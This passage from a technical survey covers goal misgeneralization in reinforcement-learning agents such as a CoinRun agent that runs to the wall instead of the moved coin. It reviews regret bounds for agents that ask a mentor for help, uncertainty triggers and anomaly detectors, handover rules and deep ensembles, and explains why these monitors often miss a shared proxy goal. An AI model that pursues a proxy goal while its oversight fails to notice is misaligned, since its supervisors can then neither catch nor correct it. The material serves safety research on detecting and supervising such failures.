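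*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, since an agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some moves may be irreversible, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. It starts with no knowledge and never sees its reward. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same start, minus the agent's total reward, so an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of *T* − 1.

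The algorithm has the same structure as before. The new part of the proof splits regret in two, using what the mentor would earn in the states the agent reaches. One part is the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and the other is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. A bad move can put the agent on a worse path for at most *T* steps, so the loss from worse states is at most *T* times the total regret in the catastrophe problem. That total goes to zero, so the product is sublinear.

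Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the agent would ask on about 3% of steps if the state has one dimension and on about 53% if it has ten. A colour image from CoinRun consists of 12,288 numbers, and if each counted as a dimension, the agent would ask on 99.9% of steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

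The conditions on the mentor's policy and the class still apply, but the mentor need not be optimal. Local generalization must now hold for the transition probabilities, so that using the mentor's advice from a similar state leads to similar next states. The agent must observe its state completely and compute distances exactly. The basic proof covers two actions, and a standard construction extends it to more by turning the choice into a yes-or-no question about each action. The algorithm must also be given *T*, though another standard construction removes that requirement.

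The theorem does not cover an agent that has already been trained into a proxy goal. The agent in the proof learns by imitating the mentor from its first step. If one of its candidate policies were "run to the wall", a single spot check in which the mentor turned back for a coin would lower that policy's weight. A CoinRun agent whose training has ended has no weights on candidate policies to adjust, so it would keep making mistakes as long as the distance test did not trigger.

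### A guarantee without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that has already learned a policy and has nobody to ask for help. In each round, it observes an input and either commits to its policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

The rule for when to abstain changes slightly here. If a right action earns *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, committing earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, so abstaining is better once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 1 and *L* = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. A cautious agent now gives up the reward it could have earned by committing. It also learns less, because it never finds out what that reward would have been.

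Liaw and Plaut choose one input, the origin, to represent a fully familiar situation, and measure how far out-of-distribution any input is by its distance from the origin. They assume that the reward for committing is positive at the origin and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the rewards at two inputs differ by at most a constant *K* times the distance between them. So at a distance *D* from the origin, committing can lose at most *KD*.

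They prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. A reward of 1 − *Kd*, where *d* is the distance, is enough to cause this.

Caution also has limits. Suppose every input lies at distance *T*, and the agent could be in either of two worlds. In the good world, committing always earns 1, and in the bad world it always earns 1 − *KT*. An agent that never commits loses *T* in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses *KT* − 1 in the bad one. The agent can't tell which world it is in without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

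Their algorithm works between these extremes:

1. It draws a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the origin and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length *T* to the power −1/(*n* + 2).
3. In each cube it commits and keeps a running average of the rewards.
4. It adds to that average a margin for noise and a margin for variation within the cube. Once the total is below zero, it abstains in that cube for good.

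The expected regret has two terms. The first comes from exploring inside the region and grows roughly as *T* to the power (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The second comes from rewards the agent gives up by abstaining farther out, and equals *T* times the probability that an input lies beyond ln *T*. For any fixed input distribution, that probability goes to zero as *T* grows, so total regret is sublinear. It can still be nearly linear when distant inputs are common or *n* is large.

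The theorem requires inputs drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, Lipschitz rewards, a positive reward for committing at the origin, well-behaved noise and a fallback that always earns 0. The agent must also know *K*, the noise level and *T*, and be able to compute distances from the origin. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real inputs may drift, that rewards may jump, and that *K* and the noise level may be unknown.

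This agent is not very cautious inside the trusted region, where it commits by default and stops only after seeing bad results. With *K* = 1 and a million rounds, the region has a radius of about 14, so a single mistake there can lose about 14 units of reward, which is tolerable over that many rounds. If a moved coin counts as a nearby input, the agent will run past it repeatedly and learn from the lost reward, but it will stand still if the input counts as distant.

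### What the distance has to know

In symbols, local generalization is the condition

|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *K*‖*s* − *s*′‖

Here μ(*s*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *s*, π is the mentor's policy, and ‖*s* − *s*′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The left side is how much following the advice that the mentor gave in *s*′ lowers that chance in situation *s*. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore. The same advice is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. They also show that without some such assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even for a simple class of policies.

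Lipschitz continuity is a condition on rewards, not on advice, but it also requires situations that call for different behaviour to lie far apart if a mistake would do serious harm. If moving a coin by a distance of 0.1 changes the right action, and the wrong action is certain to be fatal, then *K* must be at least 10. The theorems would still hold, but their bounds on regret grow with *K*.

Distance between images is a poor measure for deciding when the agent should ask for help. A CoinRun image has 4,096 pixels. Suppose the coin covers 16 of them, so moving it changes 32, and a new background changes 4,000. If every changed pixel changes by the same amount, Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, so the level with the new background is about eleven times as far from the original as the level with the moved coin. Yet only the moved coin makes the two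 goals conflict. With a threshold between the two distances, the agent would ask about the new background but not the moved coin. A threshold low enough to detect the moved coin would make the agent ask on almost every new level, because ordinary levels differ from one another by far more than 32 pixels.

Plaut replies that the distance can be measured in any encoding of the situation. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that records only the size of the spot is too crude, and a better one would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent can do without the encoding if it has some way to find the distance to the nearest familiar case, which may be easier than building the encoding.

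For CoinRun, a suitable encoding could give heavy weight to the gap between the coin and the right-hand wall. The gap is close to zero in every training level, so a moved coin would stand out. The agent would only need to detect that the gap was new, without knowing which goal was right, and recognizing object positions is much easier than recognizing intentions. The reply therefore has some merit. But every new level also differs from the training levels in many other ways, and someone or something has to give this gap more weight than the scenery. Designers who already suspect that the gap matters can simply put the coin elsewhere in some training levels. They need protection from the ambiguities they haven't thought of. For those, the proofs assume a distance measure that already separates the cases, but finding such a measure is the detection problem that goal misgeneralization makes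 hard.

Plaut concedes that computing the distances perfectly is "unrealistic". Plaut and colleagues compare it to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they describe as a major open problem. It is not known whether existing detectors approximate a suitable distance, and some results suggest they may not. *SABRE* (2026) reports that the best detector in one domain of images can, in another, rate familiar inputs as stranger than real outliers. Plaut reports that several standard detectors did no better in CoinRun than asking at random.

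Plaut also points out that smoothness assumptions have trouble representing cases where a small difference in situation separates safety from irreparable harm, a problem that a better detector would not remove. A car that comes within inches of a collision is in almost the same situation as one that collides, but only the car that collides has suffered irreparable harm. Some other guarantees avoid distances altogether by using Bayesian inference over possible worlds, which has its own requirements.

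### Asking, doing nothing and handing over control

Even a perfect trigger helps only if the response to it is good. Asking a mentor for a single action has little downside if the mentor is available, quick and right. If the mentor is wrong with probability *q* and the loss is the same, asking reduces the expected loss from *pL* to *qL*, so the agent should ask only when (*p* − *q*)*L* exceeds *h*. With *L* = 10, *h* = 1 and *q* = 0.05, the threshold for *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Bad experts can also harm an agent that learns from them. In simulations in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), data from an expert who picked actions uniformly at random did not help the learner, and data from a deliberately misleading expert could leave it worse off than when it knew nothing. An AI mentor might also have learned the same proxy goal as the agent, in which case it would approve the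 wrong action.

A single answer from the mentor may not be enough for an agent with the wrong goal. If the coin lies behind the agent and the mentor moves it one step to the left, the agent will turn round and run right again unless the trigger also fires at the next step. In Plaut's later CoinRun experiments, the mentor therefore takes control for the rest of the level. This prevents the agent from turning back but uses far more of the mentor's time. If each step of the mentor's time carries a penalty of 0.05 and 200 steps remain, the total penalty for handing over is 10. The agent should then never hand over to avoid a loss of 10, and should hand over to avoid a loss of 100 only when *p* exceeds 0.1. The handover itself can also be unsafe, as when a backup driver who has not been watching the road takes over two seconds before a crash.

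Doing nothing requires no mentor, but it isn't always safe. In CoinRun, it is harmless on empty ground and fatal in the path of a moving obstacle. A surgical robot that freezes mid-operation, or a car that stops in a fast lane, may do more harm than one that carries on. Liaw and Plaut's proof excludes these cases by assuming that abstaining always earns 0. Designers can replace inaction with a better fallback, such as pulling over to the side of the road, but they have to know in advance that it will be safe in the unfamiliar situations where the agent will use it. Plaut suggests that the agent ask for help and use a fallback until a human answers, because people may be too slow to approve each action before the agent takes it.

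False alarms are a problem whichever response the agent uses. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they cause needless shutdowns and can teach operators to ignore alerts. If operators ignore alerts, the mentor's error rate *q* also rises. Running more agents adds to the number of questions. A thousand agents that each take one step per second and ask on 1% of their steps would ask ten questions per second. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without being able to supervise them at least partially. He expects that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, and gives this as his reason for studying agents that must be cautious without help.

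## Reading doubt from the policy and from what it sees

The guarantees for cautious agents assume a distance that separates familiar situations from unfamiliar ones. Designers who want to add caution to an already trained agent have no such distance. Their agent is a neural network that turns an image into action probabilities, and they can build a trigger from those probabilities, from the network's intermediate features, or from the image itself, all without retraining the agent.

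### Signals from the action distribution

The last layer of a policy network outputs one number for each action, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

π(*a* | *s*) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

Trinh and colleagues built five triggers from these numbers. The agent asks for help when:

- the probability of its most likely action is below a threshold (maximum probability)
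- the largest logit is below a threshold (maximum logit)
- the probability of the action it has just drawn is below a threshold (sampled probability)
- the logit of that action is below a threshold (sampled logit)
- the entropy is above a threshold

The measures can disagree because the maximum logit can change while the probabilities and entropy stay the same. The agent at the edge of the chasm gives jumping right a probability of 0.98, so the logit for that action is 6.53 higher than each of the others, say 9.53 against 3. Adding 5 to every logit raises the maximum to 14.53 but leaves the probabilities and entropy unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The maximum logit can therefore respond to the overall size of the network's outputs, which may differ between familiar and unfamiliar images even when the probabilities don't.

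On about one step in fifty, this agent draws one of the 14 unlikely actions, each with a probability of 0.0014. A trigger based on the sampled action's probability can then fire when one based on the maximum probability would not. Such a trigger guards against an unlucky draw, which is useful at a chasm, but its firing doesn't show that the agent lacks knowledge.

### Signals from the image and from internal features

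A novelty signal compares the current observation with those from training. Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that dates from 2018. It trains a second network φ to map familiar observations as close as possible to a fixed centre *c*, so that they fill a small sphere. The anomaly score of a new observation *x* is its distance from the centre, for example

score(*x*) = ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖²

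and the agent asks for help when the score is above a threshold.

One advantage over comparing images pixel by pixel is that φ learns to discount scenery, because it has to map familiar levels with many different backgrounds to nearly the same point. But its training data contains no misplaced coins, so nothing rewards it for responding to one. Whether a level with a moved coin lands outside the sphere depends on how φ happens to map an input unlike those it was trained on.

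Trinh and colleagues trained one detector on raw images and another on the activations of the policy network's penultimate layer, the features from which the network computes its logits. If information about the coin is lost before that layer, a trigger that uses only those features or the action distribution cannot recover it. A detector that uses the raw image avoids this limit but has to pick out the coin from everything else on the screen.

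### Asking for one action at a time

Trinh and colleagues added these triggers to what they call the weak agent, a CoinRun agent trained with PPO on ordinary levels. When a trigger fired, the mentor chose a single action, and control then returned to the weak agent. The mentor had trained with the coin in random places and stood in for a supervisor who knows what to do in the new levels. The team ran each method on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, scoring a level 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 if it died or ran out of time.

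The score does not penalize asking for help, because the burden of asking varies so much between applications. Every action-based trigger beat the weak agent playing alone, even when the agent asked very rarely. The five triggers did about equally well. Small differences would have been hard to detect, because at a success rate of around 80%, the standard error of an average over 1,000 levels is about 0.13 points.

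A side result says something about the agent's confidence. By construction, a threshold at the 20th percentile of maximum probability fires on 20% of ordinary steps. If moving the coin had made the agent less sure of its actions overall, the same threshold would have fired more often in the new levels. It fired on very close to 20% of steps there too, and other percentiles matched in the same way. Overall, then, the agent seems to have been about as sure of its actions with the coin moved as with the coin in its usual place. (The comparison is slightly blurred because the mentor's actions changed where the character went.)

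The doubt occurred mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely at the coin, which the average does not show. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may detect at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected.

A simpler explanation is that the agent had spent too few training steps at the wall with nothing to collect to learn to favour one action there, because ordinary levels end as soon as it reaches the coin beside the wall. At a misplaced coin, it could keep going right, as it had practised on thousands of levels. If this is correct, the trigger responds to a lack of practice, which occurs only after the agent has reached the wrong goal.

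Trinh and colleagues consider such late requests far from ideal. Asking only after making a mistake largely defeats the purpose of being able to ask. They turned to Deep SVDD because the misplaced coin appears in the image as soon as it comes into view, regardless of what the agent intends to do.

Both versions of Deep SVDD scored higher than the action-based triggers. The version that used raw images was only barely better, which Trinh and colleagues think is because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The version that used the agent's features was clearly better, but it triggered requests throughout the level. The team found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin, so the higher score can't be credited to recognizing the problem.

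Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever was on the screen. It significantly outperformed all the action-based triggers and did about as well as Deep SVDD.

They suspect that random asking wins because it brings in the mentor earlier. If the character takes 60 steps to reach the wall and the agent asks at a random 10% of them, the mentor chooses about six actions along the way, and one of them may be the jump that reaches the coin. A trigger that fires mainly at the wall gives almost no help before that point, and if the mentor then takes a single step back from the wall, the agent soon undoes it.

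### Whether the agent represents the coin

To estimate how much a good trigger could improve results, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies, which they call skylines, directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, a skyline chooses between the weak agent's action and the mentor's, and PPO adjusts those choices to earn more reward. Designers could rarely do this in practice, because it requires access to the new situations, and to rewards in them, before deployment.

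Both did far better than any other method. They even did better than the mentor playing alone, so the mentor was not perfect, and a well-timed mixture of the two agents could beat either. The skylines differed in what they received as input, and this led them to ask at different times:

| Input to the skyline | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
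| Weak agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The skyline with access to the image consistently asked when the coin appeared in the middle of the level and never asked when it was absent, so the image contains enough information for a good trigger. Even with the coin present, this skyline left the weak agent in control on 88.6% of steps, which suggests it had learned more than "ask whenever there is a coin".

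The skyline that received the weak agent's features asked for help less than half as often when the coin was present as when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues found that its requests did not depend on where the coin was. It asked near ledges, where the mentor could decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the training levels had the coin on a ledge, so the skyline could earn reward this way without having to detect the coin.

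Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not capture the coin's existence, which would explain why neither the action-based triggers nor the feature-based detector responded to the coin. In ordinary levels, where the coin was always in the same place, an agent could earn its reward by going right and avoiding obstacles, so training did little to make the network track the coin. They argue that any trigger added to such an agent without further supervision is fundamentally limited, and that a good trigger must suit the algorithm that trained the agent.

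Shah and colleagues' finding that an agent does almost as well with an invisible coin points to the same conclusion. But the skyline experiment shows only which information a policy used. The features could still have contained a faint trace of the coin, and the policy PPO trained could have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn from. Training a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

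Agents trained only with the coin at the wall may still respond to it slightly. Langosco and colleagues found that such agents missed a moved coin less often than the baseline for an agent that ignores it. Their agents were different networks from the weak agent, however, and Trinh and colleagues describe training only one weak agent (the 1,000 seeds were levels, not separately trained agents). The coin probably had little influence on the weak agent's features, but the evidence doesn't show that it had none.

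If the features do leave out the coin, that would explain the agent's low uncertainty, since it would register only an ordinary stretch of level with an obvious next move. An agent that registered the coin and the wall as rival targets might hesitate between them. A detector that works from raw images doesn't have this limit, but Deep SVDD had a harder task than the image skyline. The skyline learned from rewards that the coin mattered, while Deep SVDD had only familiar images to learn from, with no indication of which differences were important.

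### Handing over the rest of the level

In a 2026 follow-up study, Czempin and colleagues let the mentor keep control until the level ends. Plaut, a co-author who summarizes the study in his research agenda, explains that they were most interested in high-stakes uses, where a mentor should take over whenever uncertainty is substantial.

They also used a different baseline. At the start of each level, it hands the whole level to the mentor with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the agent alone. If *A* is the agent's average return and *M* the mentor's, the expected return is

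(1 − *p*)*A* + *pM*

which is a straight line from the agent's score to the mentor's as *p* goes from 0 to 1. A trigger does better than the line only if it picks out the levels in which the agent needs help, or hands over at a better moment.

The returns in the study range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even without help the agent collected the coin in roughly four levels out of five, presumably often because the coin was in its path. If *A* is 8.2 and *M* is 9.6, handing a random half of the levels to the mentor gives 8.9. A trigger that asks for help equally often could add at most about 0.7 to that, unless the agent and the mentor together can beat the mentor alone.

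Two simple methods did best: the maximum-probability trigger, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble, which asks when several separately trained models disagree, beat the straight line. The ensemble's models may all have learned the same wrong goal, in which case they would rarely disagree. Plaut hypothesizes that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those that researchers on out-of-distribution detection usually study. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

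Trinh and colleagues use "random" for the method that Czempin and colleagues, in the later study, call "Heuristic". The later study uses "random" for the choice at the start of a level.

| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a request | Mentor chooses one action | Mentor plays the rest of the level |
| Fixed probability of asking at each step | "Random": beat the action-based triggers, about equal to Deep SVDD | "Heuristic": the best method |
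| Random choice at the start of the level | Not reported | "Random": the baseline |
| Maximum probability | Better than no help, worse than asking at random on each step | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | Better than the action-based triggers | No better than the baseline |

The maximum-probability trigger and Deep SVDD swapped ranks between the studies, and the new hand-over rule can explain both changes. If the maximum-probability trigger still fires mostly at the right-hand wall, one request there is now enough for the mentor to take over, walk back to the coin and collect it. In the 2024 study, the same request led to only one step to the left.

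Deep SVDD loses an advantage under the new rule. In 2024, its requests were scattered through the level, so the mentor made many small corrections, much as it did with random asking. Now the mentor plays the rest of the level after the first request. The anomaly score may depend mainly on something that stays the same throughout a level, such as unusual scenery. If so, the detector would hand over some levels almost immediately and others never. Because scenery has nothing to do with whether the agent will miss the coin, this would amount to choosing levels at random. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the result.

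In both studies, asking with a fixed probability at every step did at least as well as every signal meant to detect a problem.

### Why random asking acts as a time limit

Asking at random on each step sounds unselective, but when the mentor keeps control, it selects the levels that last a long time. If the agent asks with probability *q* at each step, the probability that the mentor has taken over by step *t* is

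1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*

If *q* is 0.005, the mentor has a 26% chance of taking over during a level that the agent finishes in 60 steps. An agent that misses the coin and waits at the wall would stay there until the 1,000-step limit, so the mentor has a 99.3% chance of taking over at some point.

Collecting the coin ends the level, so long levels are mostly ones where the agent has missed it. The rule therefore brings in the mentor on the right levels without using the image or the agent's probabilities. Plaut describes the idea as asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it. A fixed limit would make the logic clearer, since handing over at step 200 would not interrupt levels that take 60 steps and would leave the mentor up to 800 steps to go back for the coin.

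This works only because the agent loses nothing but time by reaching the wall, and the mentor can still earn the full reward. Plaut points out that a goal is more worrying when pursuing it is actively harmful, and suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

In that version, the time limit would fail. Suppose touching the wall at step 60 is fatal unless the coin is there. With *q* = 0.005, the mentor would arrive in time in only 26% of the levels with a moved coin. Raising *q* to 0.05 would bring this to 95%, but the mentor would also take control in 95% of the levels that the agent would have won in the same number of steps. Because good and bad levels now last equally long, the rule does no better than choosing levels at random at the start. A maximum-probability trigger that fires at the wall would also be too late.

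Plaut's coffee robot has the same problem, because it could knock over the vase well within the time it normally takes to make coffee. A time limit can stop a robot that is stuck, and it is a crude way to detect that an expected reward has not arrived, but it gives no protection against damage done before the limit is reached. The best results in the follow-up study are evidence about recovering from a harmless mistake and provide very little evidence about preventing a harmful one.

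### Nineteen other environments

CoinRun with a moved coin tests only one game and one kind of change. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, evaluating more than 2,600 policies. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, is named after the problem of learning to yield and request control. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), stresses that the problem is hard because the agent has no contact with the mentor during training and must work with it in new environments.

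Unlike in the CoinRun studies, each request for help in the benchmark reduces the agent's reward by α*R̄*, where *R̄* is the mentor's average reward per step and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the mentor earns a total reward of 10 in a level of 100 steps, *R̄* is 0.1, and at α = 0.5 each request reduces the reward by 0.05. At α = 1, an agent that asks for help at every step ends up with a total reward of about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of its average return across several values of α.

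The methods include the maximum probability, the maximum logit, the entropy, the margin (the difference between the two highest probabilities) and the energy, which is based on ln Σ e^(z_b). The energy and the maximum logit both change when all the logits rise together. Danesh and colleagues also tested asking at random, and they tested Deep SVDD on every combination of images, internal features and action probabilities.

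Even the most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Logit-based triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, though the comparison may be a little unfair to Deep SVDD, which Danesh and colleagues ran with default settings.

They also trained an oracle the same way as the skylines in CoinRun, with access to the mentor and the test environments. The oracle's way of generating policies improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The gap was especially large in five robotic manipulation tasks. In one, which involves packing pairs of objects into boxes, the worst version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method 0.73. In the other four, the oracle led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

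The oracle performed better in 15 of the 19 environments when given raw observations than when given only the agent's features or outputs. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone does not learn useful uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This agrees with the CoinRun skylines, although the result here may have nothing to do with a wrong goal.

Danesh and colleagues do not classify their environments by type of failure. Their descriptions of the training and test versions show that the changes mainly test skill:

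| Environments | Change between training and testing | Does it separate a proxy from the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey and LavaGap (grid navigation) | Larger grids and a wider lava gap | No |
| DistShift (grid navigation) | A harder layout | No, because the goal stays in the same corner |
| 11 video games, including CoinRun and a maze | Easy levels, then hard levels | Not by design |
| 5 robotic manipulation tasks | Objects with new shapes and colours | Not by design, though it could happen by accident |

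The list includes CoinRun, but not the version with the moved coin. The agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, where its main problem is probably staying alive.

DistShift comes closest to a test for a wrong goal. The goal is always in the top right corner, so an agent can succeed by learning to go to the corner. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) examines an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree, and reports that the agent had solved this particular layout without learning the general goal. Confirming this required test levels with the goal in random places, which the standard environment does not provide.

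The manipulation tasks are less clear examples of misgeneralized goals. A robot that has learned to recognize a bowl by its colour might smoothly put a block in the wrong object when the colours change. That would be a kind of misgeneralized goal, but the benchmark's scores do not distinguish it from clumsiness.

Danesh and colleagues also chose their thresholds in a way that favours detecting clumsiness. Neither the mentor nor the test levels are available in advance, so they simulated both. A half-trained copy of the agent stood in for the learner, the fully trained agent stood in for the mentor, and the two worked together on training levels. A good threshold in this simulation triggers a request for help when the half-trained agent is about to blunder.

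This is a clever substitute when the expected problem is a lack of skill, but it would not work for a wrong goal. In the original CoinRun problem, both agents would have trained with the coin at the wall, and the simulation would use levels where it was still there. The "mentor" would run to the wall too, so a threshold that detected a conflict between the wall and the coin would do no better in the simulation.

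The benchmark therefore can't show how well these signals detect wrong goals, but it is useful for comparison. Doubt about actions should be most informative when an agent lacks skill, because an agent that can't tell how to clear an obstacle may well spread its probability over several actions. Simple triggers performed nearly as well as the oracle in three environments, including LavaGap and Climber. In LavaGap, a wrong step is fatal, and according to Danesh and colleagues, the agent's confidence drops sharply near the dangerous places. In Climber, a vertical climbing game, the triggers separated difficult but familiar obstacles from new ones.

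In many of the other environments, the same signals fell well short of the oracle even though the goal had not moved. Their poor performance in CoinRun may therefore come partly from a general weakness that the wrong goal makes worse. Separating the two effects would require testing the same agent on harder levels with the coin at the wall and on ordinary levels with the coin moved, and comparing the triggers at the same rate of asking.

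## Disagreement among several trained models

A CoinRun agent that has learned to run to the wall has no competing goal for a trigger to detect. Another agent trained on the same levels might have learned to go for the coin, and the two would then act differently whenever the coin was off the path to the wall. Designers can therefore train several agents and have the system ask for help when they disagree. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) gives the standard method, which is to train several networks with the same architecture on the same data and change only the random seed. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Together the networks form a deep ensemble, whose prediction is the average of its members' predictions.

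### Splitting the total uncertainty

Let π₁, …, π_M be the action distributions of *M* members in the same situation, let π̄ be their average, and write *H* for entropy. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(π̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(π_m) + I

The sum is the expected entropy, the average of the members' individual entropies. Designers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. *I* is the mutual information between the action and the choice of member, or how much knowing which member was in control would reduce uncertainty about the action. Designers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

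Suppose there are four members and two actions, "right" and "back":

| Probability each member gives to "right" | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.573 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in the last two rows. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases to doctors who contradict one another and doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis.

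When all four members favour "right", the mutual information is zero regardless of the designers' intended goal, which does not appear in the formula. It rises only if the members have learned different goals and those goals require different actions in the current situation. The second requirement is an advantage because, unlike entropy over goals, the mutual information of a coin-seeker and a wall-seeker is close to zero on an ordinary level, where both run right. A mixed ensemble would trigger a request for help at the misplaced coin, before the agent had passed it, and rarely elsewhere.

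Mutual information is also a sensible quantity for a cautious agent to measure. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) relates it to regret, the extra loss from using the trained predictor instead of the best possible one, which a well-informed mentor could remove. For a learner that averages over hypotheses by Bayes' rule, mutual information equals the regret it should expect under a logarithmic loss. But that expectation covers only the hypotheses the learner holds, so an ensemble of four wall-seeking members has an expected regret of zero however much reward the agent is about to lose.

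Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty and found that some methods ranked near the top on one test and near the bottom on another. An ensemble that is good at detecting unfamiliar images may therefore be poor at detecting serious mistakes.

### Why members tend to share a proxy

Standard ensemble training does not push members towards different goals. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out that every member of an ensemble is biased towards simple functions. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that this bias can be extreme, with networks using only the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicts just as well. If going right is easier to learn than finding the coin, it is easier for every random seed, so the members may all learn to go right.

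A larger ensemble doesn't help much. Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of producing a coin-seeker. An ensemble of five would contain only wall-seekers 95% of the time, and designers would need about 300 models for a 95% chance of including at least one coin-seeker. Even then, one coin-seeker among 300 would hardly change the mutual information.

Jain and Bates measured which part of the uncertainty these ensembles capture. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted copies of the training data, using several seeds for each copy, to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed. Across four classification tasks involving natural photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the uncertainty due to the data was between 11% and 66% as large as the uncertainty due to the seed. Ordinary deep ensembles tracked the seed component closely. Jain and Bates take this as support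 for ensembles, because ensembles capture the larger part of an estimate that they prove is correct in the limit of unlimited data.

Their theorem assumes that the data can eventually identify the right model, in which case mutual information shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. That assumption fails in CoinRun, because ordinary levels never reduce the uncertainty about whether the goal is the coin or the wall. Yet an ensemble may show almost none of that uncertainty from the start.

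In *Position* (2025), Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman divide a model's expected error into noise in the data, bias and variance. Variance is the scatter of different training runs around their average prediction, and bias is the gap between that average and the truth. The spread of an ensemble can reflect only variance, so it misses a proxy goal that every run learns, which is entirely bias. They demonstrate this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on its left side, where there is almost no noise. An ensemble of ten networks failed to follow the oscillations, but its members failed in similar ways, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low there. The ensemble misclassified much of its error as noise. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately.

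A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), proves that if a model is calibrated for epistemic uncertainty, its spread cannot encode bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. In CoinRun, calibration matters on levels where the coin is not in its usual place. Checking it there would require scored examples of those levels, and these would already show which goal is right without the ensemble.

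Heiss and colleagues add that an ensemble's diversity depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which designers usually choose for other reasons. Their method, JUCAL, corrects the spread after training. It replaces each member's logits *f_m* with *f̄* + *c*(*f_m* − *f̄*), where *f̄* is the average across members, and picks *c* (along with a second constant that adjusts the members' own uncertainty) to fit held-out data. This can enlarge a disagreement that is too small. But if all members have learned to run to the wall and have nearly the same logits, *f_m* − *f̄* is close to zero and remains so when multiplied by any reasonable *c*.

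### How often members are wrong together

Image classification allows cleaner tests of shared bias than games do, because experimenters can make a misleading cue match the label perfectly in training. Pagliardini and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. In testing, the pairing was random and the vehicle determined the label, so a model that used only the digit would classify half the images correctly.

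Ordinary models scored 50.0% on the vehicle test, and the variation between runs rounded to zero. In a similar test with digits and clothing, they scored 52.9%, varying by 0.1 points. If such a model is right whenever the digit and the clothing agree, it must be wrong on about 94% of the images where they conflict. Any two of these models would then give the same wrong answer on at least 88% of those images. For the vehicles, that figure would be close to 100%.

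Lee and colleagues tested an ordinary ensemble of two models on bird photographs. In the training images, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The ensemble's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 34.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Using labelled test images to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%. The gain would have been far larger if either member had learned to classify by the bird, so both must have relied mainly on the background.

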